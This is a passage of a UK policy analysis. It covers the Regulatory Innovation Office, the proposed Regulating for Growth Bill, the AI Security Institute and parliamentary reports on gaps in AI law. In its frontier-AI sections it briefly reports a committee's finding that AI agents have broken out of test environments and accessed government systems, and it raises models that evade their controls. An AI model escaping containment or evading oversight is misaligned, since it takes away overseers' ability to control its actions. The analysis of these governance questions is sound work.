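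Kingman and Vadera argue that rules pile up because government is under constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services instead of departments' own budgets. They cite survey figures suggesting that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They want government to keep the 25% target for administrative costs, but also to measure the cost of doing what the rules require and keep the total no higher than it was in July 2024.

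Measuring these costs makes sense, but a limit on the total could create pressure to weaken useful protections. In the triage example, the clinician's salary is a cost of regulation and catching heart attacks is a benefit. If the limit covered only costs, the clinician's check would count as a burden even if it saved lives.

### The office's part

The Regulatory Innovation Office does not appear to run the Lab, so objections to the Lab are probably not objections to the office's own work. DSIT's call for evidence does not mention the office and lists a contact in DSIT's AI Regulation and Readiness team. The July progress report mentions the office in connection with the Airlock and pavement delivery robots, but not the Lab.

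The office does have a stake in the sandbox powers, though. The UK government says it is working with the office on a lawful route to market for delivery robots, and plans to test them in a sandbox where local leaders would control the services in their area. Ministers say safety and making sure disabled people don't lose out will remain a top priority. A robot blocking a pavement could force a wheelchair user into the road. Whether ministers keep this promise will depend on who sets the conditions of the trial and who can stop it.

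### The Regulating for Growth Bill

Almost none of the promised safeguards has its own legal text. Ordinary consumer, equality and negligence law already exists, but no legal text yet sets out the red lines that would stop ministers from suspending parts of it. The government announced the bill in the King's Speech in May 2026. In September the new Chancellor, John Healey, promised sandbox powers "ready to deploy next year", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On 25 November Business Quarter still called the bill "proposed", and no published text has been found. To use the powers in 2027, ministers would need to pass the bill and then legislate for each sandbox.

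Healey also said that public consultations are "not always required", and encouraged departments to find other ways of getting views from the public and experts. He was talking about policymaking in general, using the examples of a railway and compulsory microchips for cats. But unless the bill requires consultation, ministers might suspend a rule, or abolish it after a trial, without formally consulting the people it protects.

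The bill would also strengthen the Growth Duty. *Randalls Kings Speech May2026 Background Notes on Bills* (2026), a copy of the government's briefing on the speech, names Natural England, the Environment Agency and the HSE among the regulators that would get a clear legal mandate to "prioritise growth" and have to report on how they carried it out. Ministers would gain a statutory power to issue steers that define what growth means for each regulator, which could help the many regulators who told the National Audit Office that they did not know.

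The briefing promises to do all this "without undermining regulators' core objectives", such as safety. That wording protects regulators if the bill puts safety first whenever it conflicts with growth. If regulators only have to balance the two, one that refuses a risky product may find it harder to defend its decision to ministers. The difference matters more for the HSE than for a regulator that mainly oversees prices.

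A statutory steer would carry more weight than the letter on drones that the office helped ministers send to the CAA. The government has not said whether the office would help write statutory steers.

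## The AI Security Institute and the gap between product rules and frontier AI

Many AI products run on a general-purpose model that another company developed. The Regulatory Innovation Office helps product makers deal with regulators' existing rules. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023, tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for serious risks.

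| | Regulatory Innovation Office | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | Rules and procedures that hold up new products | Dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as helping with cyberattacks |
| Whom does it work with? | Regulators, start-ups and trade associations | AI developers, the US government and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| What powers does it have? | None over regulators, but it has grants and ministers' backing | None over developers, who choose whether to cooperate |
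| What would count as success? | Useful products reach people sooner, with no loss of protection | Developers fix a serious danger before it does harm |

Neither body can give orders, but the government has much more influence over a British regulator than over an American AI company. AISI has to ask developers for access. In May 2024 a committee of MPs was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given AISI access to their models before release, according to WiredGov, a government news service. In October 2026 AISI was testing the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

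### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle said his department dealt with those subjects.

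People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told LBC that the government had previously promised to tackle a wider range of harms through AISI, and that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with them. Hogarth and Birtwistle could both be right if bias was part of the institute's stated job but never its main work.

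Others objected to the politics of the change. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI, which carry their own risks. A commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), treated the new name as part of a British shift from AI safety towards the priorities of the new US administration.

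Other critics objected because they wanted less attention to risk. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. That would have brought AISI much closer to the Regulatory Innovation Office's job of promoting new technology.

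### Who checks for everyday harms

The Regulatory Innovation Office was four months old when AISI changed its name, and the critics quoted above were not talking about the office. But their complaint is relevant to the argument over the growth policy, because if AISI leaves bias and harm to consumers to other bodies, sector regulators become the main check on those problems, and pressure on those regulators to move faster matters more. This is an inference from two separate debates, and no critic appears to have made it in this form.

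AISI would not check whether recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants, and an employer can buy such software without a regulator having tested it. A rejected applicant could bring a claim under equality law, but may never learn that software was involved. Much then depends on whether a regulator has the time and will to investigate.

Regulators say they are short of resources. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, which covered a February 2026 hearing. In a June debate republished in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*, a peer said that job seekers, benefit claimants, teachers and teenagers were already suffering harms that nobody was addressing.

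The inference applies more to the growth policy than to the office. The office's AI work is mostly about healthcare, and its six technologies do not include recruitment, policing or welfare benefits. The Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection and therefore much automated decision-making, also reported no such pressure.

Others think the two bodies' tasks are compatible because they deal with different risks, which was roughly Kyle's position in 2025. Approving a delivery robot faster does not make it easier to build a biological weapon, and expertise in such weapons gives no special insight into whether the robot will block a wheelchair. Safety work may even help the office. In *Guardrails for growth*, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) argue that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it.

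This is convincing for most of the office's work, but less so for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The committee reports that agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. If a hospital bought an agent to manage its appointments and gave it access to patients' records, a regulator would need to know whether the agent books the right patients and whether the model inside it might evade its controls. AISI is the obvious body to ask, but it can only answer if the developer has let it test the model.

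### AISI's move to the Cabinet Office

AISI and the Regulatory Innovation Office both belonged to DSIT until July 2026, so the same ministers could settle disagreements between them. AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, while the Regulatory Innovation Office probably moved to the business department.

The move puts some distance between AISI and the ministers responsible for attracting investment, but AISI's new department, the Cabinet Office, has its own reasons to want AI in use quickly. It also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, and its new AI Taskforce is supposed to create opportunities for growth.

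Sharing knowledge may also be harder. For example, a central team for the AI Growth Lab would now probably have to work across two departments to draw on AISI's expertise. Kyle had also said that DSIT was dealing with bias, but DSIT no longer exists. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), Ball says AI policy is split between the business department, the culture department and the centre of government, and warns that it may be spread too thinly for anyone to grasp.

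One minister, Kanishka Narayan, does connect the two sides. He became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department on 20 July, and attends Cabinet. Ball questioned how much of the work Narayan would oversee from day to day.

### Gaps in protection

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, made the most detailed criticism of the existing rules. The committee had taken more than 70 pieces of written evidence. The report criticises the law on AI and the government's approach to it, not the Regulatory Innovation Office.

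The committee found that British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system. An employer or a council can therefore be responsible for a fault that only the developer could have prevented, and large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Medical devices are a partial exception, but their makers provide safety evidence about the product, not about everything else the underlying model can do.

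The committee also did not think it was enough for a person to make the final decision, since a manager who approves whatever the software suggests is not exercising meaningful control.

The committee called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, while low-risk ones, such as shopping assistants, would face lighter rules. Some uses would be illegal, including software that infers people's emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including ones that can evade human control. It wanted one law to cover everyday harms and frontier risks, instead of leaving the first to sector regulators and the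 second to AISI.

Prior approval would create new hurdles for some products while the office is trying to remove old ones. The two aims could still coexist if the approvals covered only dangerous uses.

Campaigners said in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government's reply was due by 14 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the reply came on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. This strengthens the inference about everyday harms, because ministers are relying on sector regulators for protection and also want regulators of this kind to do more for growth.

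*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, is mainly about frontier AI. The MPs identified ten gaps, including:

- Nobody has a legal right to test a model before release.
- Developers do not have to report serious incidents, or let independent experts verify their claims about safety.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
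- Safeguards are too weak for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and which are difficult to control afterwards.
- Whistleblowers at AI companies need better protection.

The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". If its scientists thought a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, voluntary cooperation would not guarantee that anyone acted. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, later complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic, a leading American developer, had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

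The committee also wanted to protect the cooperation that AISI depends on. Developers may be less open with testers who can halt their models, which is a good reason to give any such power to a separate regulator. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk to accept, much as the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had recommended in May.

A British power to halt models would have limits because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and the MPs acknowledged that these companies are beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Ministers might be able to stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but not from training it abroad.

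### International agreement first

In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it has not published an AI Bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Peers separately asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

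Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but the law does not ban developing the model. Copyright law also does not make a model safer if the developer trains it abroad.

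The government's tone changed at the end of November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AISI had written to him on 29 November, warning that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by Byrne, Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. The first three cover several of the gaps the MPs had identified, but they have no legal force.

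Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. Asked about an AI Bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the summit. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable for a bill.

In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Some evidence supports the worry about access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no AI law, so the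 four-percentage-point difference between it and the EU, which has one, is a better guide to how a law might affect access, though that difference could also have other causes.

Not all developers oppose national rules. OpenAI supports binding British requirements for the few companies that make the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

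### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has proposed one legal power before any international agreement. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest aim: to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

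Smith, a critic of the clause, thinks it goes much further. In her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, require developers to run tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered by the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. She also complained that the government had tabled the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

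If Smith is right about its scope, the clause would let the government compel some of the testing that AISI now does by consent. It would still do little for job applicants rejected by biased software, because the bill is about cyber security and essential services. Burnham himself accepted that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

On 2 December Business Quarter still called the measure a bill, and it is unclear whether Parliament has accepted the clause. For now, a developer can refuse to let AISI test a model and still release it in Britain.
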